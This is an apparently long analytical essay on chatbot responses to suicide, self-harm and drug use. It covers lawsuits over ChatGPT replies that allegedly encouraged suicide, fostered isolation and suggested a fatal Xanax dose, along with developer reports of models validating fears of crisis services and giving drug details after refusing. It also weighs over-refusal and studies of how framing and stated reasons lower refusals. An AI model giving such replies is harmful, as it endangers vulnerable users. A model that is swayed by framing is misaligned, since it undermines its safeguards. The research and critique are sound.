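Two lawsuits describe ChatGPT using the language of choice and obligation with young men who then died by suicide. The first concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his suicide coach and systematically isolated him from people who loved him, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

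The AI Incident Database's *Into the Chatbot Abyss* (2025) quotes extensively from their complaint. Five days before his death, Adam allegedly told ChatGPT that he didn't want his parents to think they had done something wrong. ChatGPT allegedly replied that this didn't mean he owed them survival, and that he didn't owe it to anyone.

Adam was worried about his parents. He had not asked whether he had a duty to live, but the alleged reply treated his worry as an obligation he was free to reject. The reply does contain a reasonable idea, since few people think that a parent's feelings should give them ownership of a child's life. But like help with a farewell note, it could weaken a reason for staying alive while appearing only to relieve guilt. Mill's principle also doesn't apply to Adam, because he was 16.

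According to the complaint, ChatGPT also told Adam that his brother had met only the version of Adam that Adam let him see, while ChatGPT had seen everything and was still his friend. If that is accurate, ChatGPT could not justifiably cite Adam's independence as a reason to help him. Beauchamp and Childress ask whether a choice is free of controlling influences, and a confidant that presents itself as closer than family might be such an influence.

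OpenAI denied responsibility in a November 2025 court filing, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). The company called the death a tragedy but said that a full reading of the chat history shows ChatGPT did not cause it. It said the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told the chatbot he'd had recurring suicidal thoughts in the years before he started using it. His parents allege that OpenAI's systems detected how serious the conversations were and did not end them, Fortune (2025) reported.

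Both accounts can be largely true. The terrible sentence about owing nobody could still have done harm despite a hundred referrals, but it was one sentence among thousands of messages and isn't enough to establish what caused his death.

The case of Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old Texas graduate, tests the argument on an adult. He died in July 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI in November. TechCrunch reported, from chat logs in the lawsuit, that when he was avoiding contact with his mother on her birthday, ChatGPT told him he didn't owe anyone his presence just because of a date on a calendar. CNN reported that on his last night it told him he wasn't rushing and was simply ready. OpenAI told CNN that the situation was heartbreaking, that it was reviewing the filings, and that it trains ChatGPT to recognise distress, calm the conversation and guide people towards real-world support.

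*Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction* (Chia, Wong and Pan, 2026) reproduces part of CNN's account of the final exchange as an example of a harmful crisis conversation. Shamblin wrote that it was nearly four in the morning and that he had finished his cider, and ChatGPT replied with a farewell and admiration for how he had handled the night. The hour and the alcohol he mentioned were both reasons to doubt that this was a considered choice. By calling him ready, the chatbot allegedly made a judgment that Oregon asks two doctors to make, and it relied on the word of a man who had been drinking. One of the harmful traits that Chia and colleagues study, "normalizing finality in crisis", describes that reply well.

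None of the alleged replies quoted here contains operational detail. They count as harmful help only if they made the deaths more likely. The families claim they did, and OpenAI denies this in the Raine case.

The litigation is still at an early stage. At the end of January 2026, Judge Stephen M. Murphy of San Francisco ordered that a group of California cases be coordinated. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13 cases, while MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports 12 and adds that the judge paused them until a trial judge took over. The court's order, *Order Re* (2026), lists both Raine and Shamblin.

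MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reported that Ethan P. Schulman, the trial judge by August, approved a team of lawyers to lead for the plaintiffs. Microsoft is also a defendant. The group has since grown to 33 lawsuits, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). On 1 December, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* reported that the families were still learning whether the law can hold OpenAI responsible.

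### Agreeing that help is frightening

A milder form of the same deference appears in current models. When a distressed user says that they don't want to call a crisis line or see a doctor, a model may agree that their fears make sense. In July 2026, Anthropic observed that Claude Opus 5's long replies sometimes validated users' fears about seeking help, even while urging them to seek it. In September, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 sometimes did the same and mildly amplified users' earlier bad experiences with crisis services. These remarks always came in replies that discouraged self-harm and directed the user to human support, but Anthropic considers them undesirable in any context.

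A model has understandable reasons for responding this way. Counsellors learn to acknowledge a feeling before challenging it, and contradicting a frightened person rarely works. Some of the fears are also reasonable, since a call to a crisis line can lead to contact with the emergency services and some people have had awful experiences in hospital. Anthropic counts it as an improvement that Mythos 5.1 did not give users unconditional assurances about confidentiality. So the model can't simply tell the user there is nothing to fear.

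The model can acknowledge the fear without endorsing the conclusion. For example, it can say that a bad experience with one service would put anyone off, then ask what would make a second attempt bearable or whether a friend could make the call with the user. If the model adds its own reasons for avoiding help, it is strengthening the user's view rather than respecting it. Deference can also be good, as in Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5, where reviewers praised the model for keeping to users' own accounts of their experiences and not making assumptions about their motives.

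It is unclear how much harm the validation does. Anthropic gives no figure for how often it occurs. In the multi-turn suicide and self-harm tests over the API, Mythos 5.1 scored 60% and Opus 5 scored 69%, with overlapping margins of error. With claude.ai's system prompts, Opus 5 scored 90% and Fable 5.1 scored 94%. But these scores cover every kind of lapse, and no outside study has tested whether agreeing that hospitals are bad makes people less likely to call. It would be surprising if agreeing made an already reluctant user more likely to call.

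### What the companies' principles allow

OpenAI and Anthropic have both written that their models should respect autonomy and should not help people hurt themselves, but they combine these principles differently.

OpenAI's October 2025 Model Spec ranks its instructions and aims to maximise users' autonomy "to the extent it is safe and feasible". It places as many rules as possible at the lowest level, where users can override them, partly to avoid being paternalistic. Neither users nor developers can override the rules at the top level, which include those against causing direct physical harm. The spec cites self-harm instructions as a direct conflict between empowering a user and preventing harm. It also tells the assistant not to let a moral appeal in a user's message, or its own earlier replies, alter how it interprets a higher rule. On that reading, a user who says "it's my life" may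 change the tone of the answer, but the assistant should still withhold the instructions.

The Spec's section on self-harm prohibits the assistant from encouraging self-harm as well as from giving instructions for it. Under another section, the assistant should support users' real-world relationships and not foster isolation. The replies that the Raine and Shamblin families describe would break these rules, although both users died before OpenAI published this version. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that its models do not yet fully follow it.

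Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, relies more on judgment. Under the January 2026 version, Claude should respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives. If someone wants help with a legal activity that is dangerous only to themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their autonomy and generally lean towards autonomy.

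The preference for autonomy seems meant for things like risky sports or an unusual diet. Read literally, it could also cover suicide, which is not a crime in the United States or Britain, but Anthropic evidently doesn't intend that. Under the constitution, Claude follows safe-messaging guidelines on suicide and self-harm by default and must always give basic safety information when a life is at risk. A separate document describes Anthropic's aim of preventing content that promotes or facilitates either.

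OpenAI's ranking is harder to argue with, which is useful in long conversations, where a user can keep arguing. Anthropic's approach handles cases that a fixed rule might get wrong, such as the patient who wants to stop dialysis, but it relies on the model to detect when a conversation about a risky choice has become one about suicide. A user can make that change gradually and keep calling it their own decision.

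### The case against paternalistic models

The objection to cautious models is strongest for ordinary adults. Most people who ask about overdoses, fasting or the law on assisted dying are not in danger. They are nurses, novelists, worried relatives, students and people who have just watched a documentary. An adult can lawfully read about almost all of this in a library without explaining why, and a librarian who demanded a reason would be overstepping. On this view, a model should presume that users are competent, as the law does, and should not drop that presumption because of a sad remark earlier in the conversation.

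Refusals can also hurt the people they are meant to protect. A person who mentions suicidal thoughts and gets a helpline number instead of a conversation learns not to mention them again. They may then ask the same question in neutral words, which gives the model less information about their situation. Wealthier users can ask a friend who is a doctor, but for others the chatbot may be the only source that answers.

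Anthropic's over-refusal scores are as low on suicide and self-harm as on other topics, which suggests that its models can be careful without refusing everyone. But those tests use clearly acceptable requests, so they don't measure how often the models disappoint a competent adult whose request is disputable, the kind of user this objection is about.

The claim to lawful information is strong enough that a model shouldn't refuse to discuss suicide, hide the risks of a choice, lecture people who have already heard the warning, or assume that unhappy people can't think. It gives much weaker support to providing operational detail to someone who has just said they want to die. The librarian's policy of not asking why a reader wants a book makes sense partly because the librarian doesn't know the reader's intentions. A user who has told the model they want to die is no longer an anonymous reader,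 and a decent librarian who heard the same thing would talk to the person instead of handing over the book.

Scale makes the objection harder to answer. A user refused by one model can, for now, turn to a search engine or a book, just as a patient can see another doctor. But if most people come to look things up by asking one of a few models with similar rules, a refusal by all of them will have much the same effect as removing the book from libraries.

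## Harm reduction and the premise that the user will act anyway

A model may justify answering a dangerous question by citing the user's right to decide, or by predicting that the user will act whatever it replies. If that prediction is right, advice that makes the act less dangerous seems to do only good. Public-health workers have relied on this argument for about forty years, with good results, but they can often check whether someone will act anyway, which a chatbot usually can't do.

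### Needle exchange and naloxone

Needle exchange is a typical form of harm reduction, since it doesn't require anyone to stop injecting. An exchange gives people who inject drugs sterile needles and syringes at little or no cost, and takes back the used ones. Drug users in Amsterdam set up one of the first exchanges in 1984, when hepatitis B was spreading among them. People also catch HIV and hepatitis C by sharing needles. Using a sterile needle removes that danger but not the dangers of the drug itself.

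*High coverage needle/syringe programs for people who inject drugs* (Des Jarlais, Feelemyer and colleagues, 2013) links needle exchanges in many high-income countries to fewer blood-borne infections. The evidence is stronger for HIV than for hepatitis C. *The Cost-Effectiveness of HIV/STI Prevention in High-Income Countries with Concentrated Epidemic Settings* cites a review which found that exchanges reduced HIV transmission safely and at reasonable cost, but also cites US research that found little effect on hepatitis C. Results for hepatitis C depend partly on whether the exchange is part of a wider service that refers people to treatment.

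Naloxone is a non-addictive medicine that quickly reverses an opioid overdose and restores breathing. In the 1990s American activists began giving it to people who use drugs, often through needle exchanges, because other users often witness overdoses. *Effectiveness of naloxone distribution in community settings to reduce opioid overdose deaths* (Fischer, Asher and colleagues, 2025) pooled 41 studies covering 10,328 uses of naloxone. The person survived in 98.3% of cases where the programme had trained people who use drugs, 95.0% where it had trained relatives or other community members, and 92.4% where it had trained police.

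Those figures don't mean that naloxone saved 98 lives in every 100, because some people would have survived without it, and participants whose rescue attempt failed may have been less likely to report it. Comparisons between places are more informative. *Preventing opioid overdose with peer-administered naloxone* cites a study by Alexander Walley and colleagues (2013) in which overdose mortality was 27% to 46% lower in Massachusetts communities where programmes distributed naloxone, with the larger reduction in communities that had trained more people.

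Critics of both programmes worry that making drug use safer encourages people to take more drugs. For naloxone, *Can we prevent drug related deaths by training opioid users* finds that the limited evidence suggests the opposite, since participants in one study used less heroin six months after their training. *Pharmacy Naloxone Standing Order and Community Opioid Fatality Rates Over Time* also agrees with earlier research that rejects this concern.

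Some economists disagree. In a 2018 working paper, Jennifer Doleac and Anita Mukherjee found that US laws widening access to naloxone led to more opioid-related emergency visits and no reduction in deaths. Analisa Packham (2022) found that new needle exchanges in the United States reduced HIV diagnoses by up to 18% but increased opioid-related deaths. Many public-health researchers reject these conclusions, and such comparisons can mislead because fentanyl was spreading through the country at different speeds in those years. Both sides accept that a clean needle is safer than a dirty one, but they disagree about how many people inject as a result. A model that gives drug advice likewise needs to account for how many people use drugs because of that advice.

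### What a needle exchange knows about its clients

A chatbot has only what the user types, while a worker at a needle exchange can observe the client. The worker may never ask for a name, but someone who hands over a bag of used needles has shown that they already inject. The worker can also see an infected arm, or notice that the client is very drunk or looks about fifteen.

Clients who return for more supplies can tell the worker what happened last time, and the worker can offer a test or a place in treatment. This advantage is easy to exaggerate. Fischer and colleagues found that a median of 10.5% of participants had any follow-up data in the 18 naloxone studies that waited for them to come back, compared with 74.5% in the 12 studies that scheduled a follow-up. A regular user may well talk to a chatbot more often than a client visits an exchange, but no one examines the chatbot's user,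 and users who come to harm may stop writing.

These programmes differ most clearly from a chatbot in that they offer a bounded service. *Southern African HIV Clinicians Society guidelines for harm reduction* describes needle services as structured services that provide injecting equipment and arrange for its safe return and destruction. A naloxone kit only reverses opioid overdoses. Nobody has decided in advance where a chatbot's help ends, so after explaining how to avoid one danger, it can go straight on to the next question, which may be about making the drug stronger.

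Even a limited service can displace better help. According to *Can we prevent drug related deaths by training opioid users*, people trained to use naloxone called the emergency services in 10% to 31% of overdoses, compared with 30% to 50% for witnesses where no training programme existed. Fear of arrest and the rescuers' greater confidence each explain some of this. Someone who gains confidence from a chatbot's reply may also put off the call, but without the effective medicine these rescuers had.

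### When help lowers the expected harm

Let p be the chance that the person goes through with the act and h the harm if they do, with 0 marking the values without help and 1 the values with it. Help lowers the expected harm only if

p1 × h1 < p0 × h0

Suppose a user has a 0.5 probability of taking a drug without help, and taking it would cause 10 units of harm. The expected harm is 5. Advice reduces the harm of taking the drug to 6 units. If the probability stays at 0.5, expected harm falls to 3. If the advice makes the user feel safe enough that the probability rises to 0.7, expected harm is 4.2, which is still an improvement. The improvement disappears when the probability reaches 5/6, or about 0.83. At 0.9, expected harm is 5.4, so the user would have been better off without the advice.

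The calculation about the farewell note had the same form, but the note eased the family's suffering only slightly, so a small rise in risk cancelled the benefit. Advice that makes an act much safer can reduce harm overall even if it makes the act somewhat more likely. Naloxone is so easy to defend because it greatly reduces the chance that an overdose kills, and most of the evidence suggests it barely changes how many people take opioids.

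If the model assumes that the user will act anyway, it sets p0 at 1. Since p1 can't be higher than 1, the condition then holds whenever h1 is lower than h0, and the model no longer has to consider whether its answer encourages the user. With the numbers above, it would conclude that its advice cuts the expected harm from 10 to 6. But if the true p0 is 0.5 and p1 is 0.9, the advice increases the expected harm.

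A model also answers many people who send similar messages. Suppose 100 people ask how to take a drug more safely, of whom 30 will take it regardless and 70 are curious or undecided. Using the same harm figures, the advice reduces harm overall only if it persuades fewer than 20 of those 70 to take the drug. The 30 may be grateful for the advice and may describe accurately what they needed, but their accounts don't show how it affected the other 70.

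Meeting the condition also doesn't show that the advice is the best reply. Suppose the model instead explains the signs of an emergency and urges the user not to be alone, and that this lowers the harm to 7 without changing the probability. Expected harm is then 3.5. The more detailed advice has lower expected harm only if p1 stays below about 0.58, a much stricter limit than 0.83. All these numbers are invented. In a real conversation the real values are unknown, and so is whether the model's advice is accurate enough to make h1 lower than h0.

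The prediction that the user will act anyway is sometimes correct. Someone who has injected heroin daily for ten years will probably inject tomorrow, and someone who has swallowed the pills has already acted. The prediction is much weaker for a person who has never tried the drug, or who asks whether they should. For suicide it is usually wrong, as Seiden's follow-up of people stopped during an attempt suggests. A model that tells a wavering person "since you're going to do this anyway" treats the decision as already made.

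### Declining the dose and explaining the injection

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 gave specific guidance on using illegal drugs in harm-reduction contexts, and that it tended to help when it judged that the user would take the drugs anyway. The company had noticed similar behaviour in Claude Opus 4.8, and wrote that the line between harm reduction and enablement is hard to draw. It did not report how accurate the model's judgments about users were. Those judgments would be hard to check in testing, because a simulated user has no later behaviour to compare them with.

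By September the behaviour had a more awkward form, in which the model refused a request but then gave related details. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, withheld an injection dose but described how to inject more safely. On single-turn harmful requests through the API, graders found 94.67% of Fable 5.1's replies acceptable, compared with 96.34% of Claude Opus 5's. Anthropic attributes most of this gap to requests about illegal drugs, and smaller parts of it to disordered eating and targeted violence.

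The grading was strict, and many of the faulted replies discouraged drug use. Anthropic doesn't say how many of them a harm-reduction worker would have rejected. Workers at needle exchanges teach safer injecting, partly to prevent infections and damaged veins.

Whether advice on safer injecting reduces harm depends on who receives it. Someone who injects daily faces less harm after learning cleaner technique and is about as likely to keep injecting. The same advice may make someone who has never injected more likely to start, if not knowing how had put them off. A model often can't tell from a single message which of the two is asking.

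An opening refusal doesn't make the rest of the reply safe. It withholds one item, usually the one the user named, and the user may assume that the model has checked whatever follows. A model that refuses one item should examine the rest of its reply with the same suspicion. If a dose is too risky to give because the user might act on it, the user might also act on a technique described in the same reply.

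When users described restrictive eating, Mythos 5.1 still tended to calculate figures such as calorie needs, mostly to persuade them to eat more. A person with an eating disorder may treat these figures as limits to stay under, even though the intention is kind and a dietitian might use the same ones. Anthropic acknowledges that such numbers can become harmful benchmarks.

### Substitutes for self-harm

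Models also apply harm reduction to self-injury by suggesting that the user produce a strong but harmless sensation, or imitate the look of an injury, until the urge passes. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 suggested such substitutes more often than Claude Mythos Preview and offered a wider range. Mythos 5.1 suggested them less often than Mythos 5, which Anthropic counts as an improvement. Anthropic describes the methods as clinically contested and says research has not shown that they meaningfully reduce self-harm urges or incidents.

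Supporters have a reasonable case. An urge to self-harm often fades, so anything that gets a person through the next twenty minutes may prevent an injury. NICE, which issues clinical guidelines in England, advised in 2011 that if stopping was unrealistic in the short term, clinicians could consider harm reduction and discuss less damaging methods with the patient and the wider care team. Dialectical behaviour therapy teaches some patients to use intense sensations in a crisis. Trials suggest that the therapy as a whole reduces self-harm, but they don't show what this technique adds, because patients also have regular sessions with a therapist and learn several other skills.

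Opponents worry that a painful substitute preserves the habit of responding to distress with pain, and that imitating an injury keeps the person's attention on injury. Joiner's theory that repeated painful experiences make people more able to act on suicidal thoughts adds to this concern, although nobody has shown that mild substitutes have this effect. Ruth Wadman and colleagues surveyed and interviewed young people in Britain for a 2020 study, and many of them thought such methods were of limited use. A person who has tried one without relief may also conclude that nothing works.

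The condition for expected harm helps explain the disagreement. A substitute reduces harm if the person uses it instead of injuring themselves. It doesn't help if they injure themselves anyway, and it makes later injuries more likely if it strengthens the habit. A therapist can find out within a week or two which is happening and change the plan. A model that offers the same list of substitutes to everyone who mentions an urge has no such check. It could help more safely by continuing to talk with the person while the urge passes, asking what set it off and suggesting someone they could be with.

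### Sam Nelson

Sam Nelson, a psychology student at the University of California, Merced, died of an overdose at his home in San Jose in May 2025, aged 19. His mother, Leila Turner-Scott, gave his ChatGPT logs to the news site SFGATE, whose article *A Calif. teen trusted ChatGPT for drug advice* (2026) follows them over 18 months.

In November 2023, when he was 18, he asked ChatGPT how much kratom would get him high. Kratom is a plant product with opioid-like effects, sold widely in the United States. He said he wanted to avoid an overdose and could find little information online. ChatGPT refused within seconds and told him to see a health professional. He replied, "Hopefully I don't overdose then," and closed the tab.

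ChatGPT's later answers were very different. In February 2025, it told him that combining cannabis with a high dose of Xanax, an anti-anxiety drug, was unsafe, but it gave him specific amounts after he changed "high dose" to "moderate amount". On another occasion, when he was misusing cough medicine and considered taking much more next time, it called the plan rational and praised his "good harm reduction instincts", even though the larger dose would increase the harm.

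Two weeks before Nelson died, a friend used his account to report that Nelson had taken an enormous amount of Xanax. ChatGPT rightly said that his life was in danger and urged him to get help. Over the next ten hours, its answers became less cautious. When Nelson asked about a worrying symptom and said he didn't want to hear about the dangers, ChatGPT largely complied, telling him that the symptom was probably temporary. Craig Smolin, a toxicologist at the University of California, San Francisco, told SFGATE that he would have refused to answer without discussing the dangers.

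On his last night, Nelson said he had taken kratom and asked whether Xanax would ease the nausea. ChatGPT warned that the combination was dangerous and said to take Xanax only if he had not taken other depressants such as alcohol, but then suggested an amount. He had been drinking, and the toxicology report attributed his death to the combination of alcohol, Xanax and kratom, which probably stopped his breathing. Smolin said he would never recommend any dose of Xanax to someone using kratom.

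His parents sued OpenAI on 12 May 2026. According to ABA Journal's *Parents accuse ChatGPT of assisting in son’s drug-induced death*, they allege that ChatGPT recommended the fatal combination without warning of the risk. The log that SFGATE describes does contain a warning, so the dispute may depend on how much a warning matters when ChatGPT follows it with an amount. CBS News' *Their son died of a drug overdose after consulting ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI called the death heartbreaking and said that Nelson had used a version that is no longer available, that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care, and that it has continued to strengthen ChatGPT's responses with input from mental health experts.

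The premise that he would take drugs anyway was true only of the kratom, which he had already taken that night. He was still deciding about the Xanax, which is why he asked, and a firm no might have stopped him. ChatGPT made the safety of the Xanax conditional on a fact it didn't establish, and left a young man who had been drinking to apply that condition himself.

The logs can't show what he would have done without that answer. He had used Xanax before, he ignored the condition about alcohol, and SFGATE notes that he may also have taken a stronger drug related to kratom. In the logs, ChatGPT gave operational detail in replies that appealed to his safety, so the first two conditions for harmful help given for considerate reasons appear to be met. We don't know whether ChatGPT would have withheld the detail without that appeal. His persistence, his saved chat history or an error could also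 explain why it gave the detail.

### What withholding information costs

Nelson's first conversation is also evidence against refusing too much. He voiced a sensible worry and left after about fifteen seconds having learned nothing. ChatGPT could have declined to give an amount and still told him that kratom products vary in strength, that combining them with alcohol or sedatives can stop a person's breathing, and which signs call for an ambulance. It could also have asked what he hoped the drug would do for him. None of this would have made kratom easier to take, and he later died from the kind of combination ChatGPT could have warned him about.

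People in his position will probably keep asking. Virdi observes in *ChatGPT's Drug Advice Under Scrutiny After Teen's Overdose* that young people increasingly turn to AI for information about drugs. Many are afraid of the police or their parents, and a chatbot that says only "talk to a doctor" may send them to a forum where strangers confidently recommend doses.

Withholding help does the most harm when someone has already taken too much of a drug. The premise that the user will act anyway is then true, because the act has happened, and help can no longer encourage it. The model should immediately say that this is an emergency, tell the person to call for help, explain how to use naloxone if opioids may be involved, and answer questions about keeping someone breathing until help arrives. A lecture or a refusal at that point could lead to a death. The model also shouldn't demand proof, because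 someone who invents an overdose to get first-aid advice gains almost nothing dangerous.

Whether to give amounts is a harder question. Some people who use drugs will guess if they can't find a figure, and a bad guess can be fatal, so supporters of harm reduction have a serious argument for giving accurate numbers to people who are certain to take the drug. In an interview that PBS published, Imran Ahmed, who runs the Center for Countering Digital Hate, objected that a chatbot turns searchable information into a plan for one individual, who may regard the chatbot as a trusted companion. The plan looks personal even when the chatbot lacks the facts needed to personalize it. Any amount it gives rests on guesses about the person, what else they have taken that night, and the contents of the pill, which a drug-checking service could test before anyone swallows it.

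## Whether considerate reasons weaken refusals

A considerate reason can change what a model does even when it is a bad argument. Few studies have tested whether this happens, and fewer still isolate the considerate part of a request. The closest experiments concern scientific misconduct and experiments on AI systems, while the largest study of simulated users in crisis compares different models rather than different reasons. The evidence is better for reasons that models come up with themselves, because researchers can alter a reasoning trace and see what the model does next.

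### Changing only the reason

To show that considerate reasons weaken refusals, a study has to make the comparison that the third condition calls for, keeping the request and its place in the conversation the same and changing only the reason. It needs to compare each protective, autonomy or harm-reduction reason with a neutral sentence of similar length and warmth that gives no reason to help.

Requests that give a considerate reason should be compared with requests that give an empty one, because people sometimes respond to anything phrased as a reason. In a 1978 experiment, Ellen Langer and colleagues had someone ask to go ahead of others at a photocopier. When the request was small, 60% agreed without hearing a reason, 94% agreed when the person claimed to be in a rush, and 93% agreed when the person said only that they had to make copies. The empty reason made no difference when the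 request was larger. Models learn from human writing and may react similarly. If "because I'd like to know" weakens refusals as much as concern for a sister does, the effect doesn't come from the concern itself.

A tester could also compare the considerate reason with a self-interested one, but that comparison alone would be misleading. Suppose the model refuses less often when the user is worried about a friend than when the user wants to make money. The considerate reason may have made the model more likely to help, or the selfish one may have made it less likely to. The tester needs the neutral version to distinguish these effects.

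Small effects take a lot of testing to find. If a model refuses 90% of the time with the neutral sentence and 85% with the considerate one, a tester needs nearly 700 runs of each version for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Running one request 700 times doesn't show how the model handles other requests, so the test needs many requests. Since some reasons should change the answer, graders have to judge whether each reply was harmful as well as whether the model refused. Ideally they wouldn't know which version they were grading, though a reply that mentions the sister reveals the version.

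### The closest experiments

*Why Do LLMs Help with Scientific Misconduct Requests and What to Do* (Meguimtsop and Acuna, 2026) came closest to this design. The study used an existing set of 1,350 requests about research, four-fifths of them for help with misconduct, such as leaving out facts that readers need. Meguimtsop and Acuna picked 200 of the misconduct requests and had Claude Fable 5.1 rewrite each one with a single feature changed. Fable refused to rewrite 40 of them, and 116 pairs remained after a check for unintended changes. Eight models then answered both versions of each pair.

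Two of the features concerned the requester's reasons. In 13 pairs, the original request aimed to mislead readers and the rewrite aimed to improve the document. The refusal rate fell from 44.2% to 41%, but the margin of error runs from a fall of 9.6 points to a rise of 5.8, so the better-sounding purpose may have had no effect. In another 39 pairs, the rewrite added the requester's personal stake, and the refusal rate rose from 55% to 63%. This wariness towards selfish reasons would distort a comparison that had no neutral version.

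The form of the request mattered far more. Refusals rose from 52% to 88% when the user asked whether an action was acceptable instead of asking the model to do it. This complicates any study of considerate reasons, because such reasons often change the form of a request too. For example, a worried parent asks what grooming looks like, and an abuser who pretends to be one will probably ask the same question.

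*Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports a larger effect of stated purpose on whether models will carry out harmful experiments on other AI models. Users gave a sentence or so of rationale. When the user said that the experiment was not for research, Claude's refusal rate rose from 15–17% to 51%, and the rate for Kimi, a Chinese model, rose from 13–18% to 55%. Refusals include replies that removed the harmful core of the experiment and explained the change. Research is supposed to benefit others, so this comparison comes closer to testing a considerate rationale than anything in the misconduct study.

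But "this is not for research" implies that the harm serves no purpose, which may have raised refusals even if the research rationale did not lower them. The harm was also to an AI system rather than a person, and the study did not test fuller justifications or a user who argues back.

*DeflectBench* (2026) tested requests for fallacious arguments, such as personal attacks on an opponent, under seven framings. Refusal rates varied sharply with the framing but hardly at all with the claim under dispute. An educational framing, in which the model acts as a coach, cut refusals by Claude and GPT by more than 1.1 on Cohen's h, a measure of the difference between two percentages. A fall from 75% to 23% would score about 1.1. However, between 89.2% and 99.1% of the compliant replies under this framing labelled the fallacy as such, as a teacher would want. The framings also changed the model's role,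 the output format, the target and the stated intent together, so it is unclear which of these lowered refusals.

Meincke and colleagues showed that classic persuasion techniques, such as appeals to authority and commitment, raise compliance, but their experiments did not test concern for a third party separately. Studies of deliberate attempts to circumvent safeguards also show that wording affects compliance, but they usually change too much at once to isolate the effect of a considerate reason.

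These results make it likely that a stated purpose can weaken a refusal. They don't show that considerate purposes are especially effective, and they provide almost no evidence about protective, autonomy or harm-reduction reasons in conversations about drugs or self-harm. Such reasons probably have some effect, because developers train models to take context into account, but the size of the effect is unknown.

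### Transluce's simulated users

The largest collection of relevant conversations comes from Transluce, the nonprofit whose findings on farewell notes were discussed earlier. Its evaluation, published on 31 August 2026, covers more than 50,000 simulated conversations containing over a million messages. Transluce tested 77 model variants that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. It wrote 157 simulated users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania, many of them deliberately difficult cases. To make the simulations more realistic, it used anonymised information from OpenAI and Anthropic about how real people discuss mental health with ChatGPT and Claude.

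Automated judges then graded each conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Seven have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The other seven, which Transluce identified during the evaluation, are less clear-cut. Transluce checked the simulated users and the judges in several ways, including against human labels.

Over the API, recent models did much better than older ones. Transluce found almost no cases of them endorsing or facilitating suicide, and they directed users to human support more often. The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2% to 36% of conversations, depending on the model, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5. These older models were available only over the API by the time of the tests, so people who used them in the consumer apps may have had a different experience.

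Many of the remaining problems arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task. Recent models would still help with creative writing when details suggested it was about the user's own suicide. They would also help users prepare for death, such as by writing farewell notes to loved ones.

Accounts differ on how common such help is. Axios reported that most models give it, but Transluce's announcement reports "few remaining instances" of recent models giving practical help with preparing for death. Both can be true if most models give such help occasionally and do the creative writing more readily. The findings don't show that recent models routinely write farewell notes for people who are plainly suicidal.

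Safe and harmful behaviour also increasingly appeared in the same reply. According to Axios, a model might urge the user to seek support and then supply the requested material, whereas older models were more likely to supply it without that message. Sarah Schwettmann, Transluce's chief scientist, told Axios that models "aren't great at detecting" the distress and still help with the task. But a hotline number isn't a reason for writing a farewell note, so such replies don't by themselves meet the second condition.

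Transluce ran the same simulated users against many models, which works well for comparing models but doesn't vary the users' reasons. Because Transluce has released its transcripts, user descriptions and grading rubrics, a researcher could now test the effect of those reasons fairly easily by running a user who wants to spare their parents with and without that motive. Farewell notes are harder to test this way because a letter to one's family has to involve the family. The researcher would have to keep the letter and its recipients the same and change only what the user says the letter is for.

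Transluce also found that, apart from banners showing crisis resources, models were not generally safer in the consumer apps than over the API. By contrast, Anthropic's scores for long conversations about suicide and self-harm were much higher with the consumer app's instructions. The two organisations used different scenarios and grading, and Transluce's finding covers several companies.

Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5.1 with Mythos 5, mentioned in connection with grooming, is still the most direct statement that a recent model is open to reasons that make a request seem legitimate. Anthropic based that judgment on reading transcripts and gives no count. The simulated user also writes each message in response to the tested model, so the two models had different conversations even though the scenarios were the same. The difference between the models might partly reflect where those conversations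 happened to go.

In a separate automated audit, Anthropic also found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. Claiming authorisation is different from giving a considerate reason, but a model that takes such claims at face value may well do the same with a story about a sick friend.

### Whether models simply miss the risk

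A failure to notice the danger could explain many of the farewell notes, as Schwettmann's comment suggests. The clinician-written benchmarks that Mpathic (2026) launched in May are useful here because they test whether a model recognises risk and interprets its context, as well as whether it avoids a harmful reply. The first three cover suicide, eating disorders and misinformation.

Mpathic tested six major models on suicide and eating disorders. As Axios reported, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest overall score on the suicide role plays, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 stood out for consistently avoiding harmful responses. All six did less well on eating disorders, where the scenarios included indirect signs presented as dieting, discipline, fitness or health. (Leading AI companies pay Mpathic to advise them on improving their models, and both of the models named here have since been superseded.)

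The pattern is consistent with models missing the risk, but considerate reasons could also be weakening refusals. A user who describes severe food restriction as a fitness plan both hides the danger and gives a considerate reason to help, by implying that the plan is good for their health. If the model helps, it may have missed the eating disorder or accepted the appeal to health. A tester could distinguish these explanations by having the user disclose the disorder and still say that the plan is for their health. A model that had only missed the risk should then refuse.

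Other findings suggest that recognising a risk doesn't ensure an adequate response. GeekWire reported that, across Mpathic's three benchmarks, leading models often recognised signs of distress but consistently fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate in a real crisis. *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* (Nix, 2026) describes new research in which chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

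In *Risk and Refusal*, Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues (2026) gave eight models more than 3,000 social-media posts, most of them from people expressing suicidal thoughts or describing self-harm. Each model answered under four conditions: with the post alone, with labels describing the suicidal or self-harm content, with a response protocol that clinicians had helped write, and with both the labels and the protocol. A separate model checked the replies for 29 faults, such as ignoring what the person had said or agreeing uncritically.

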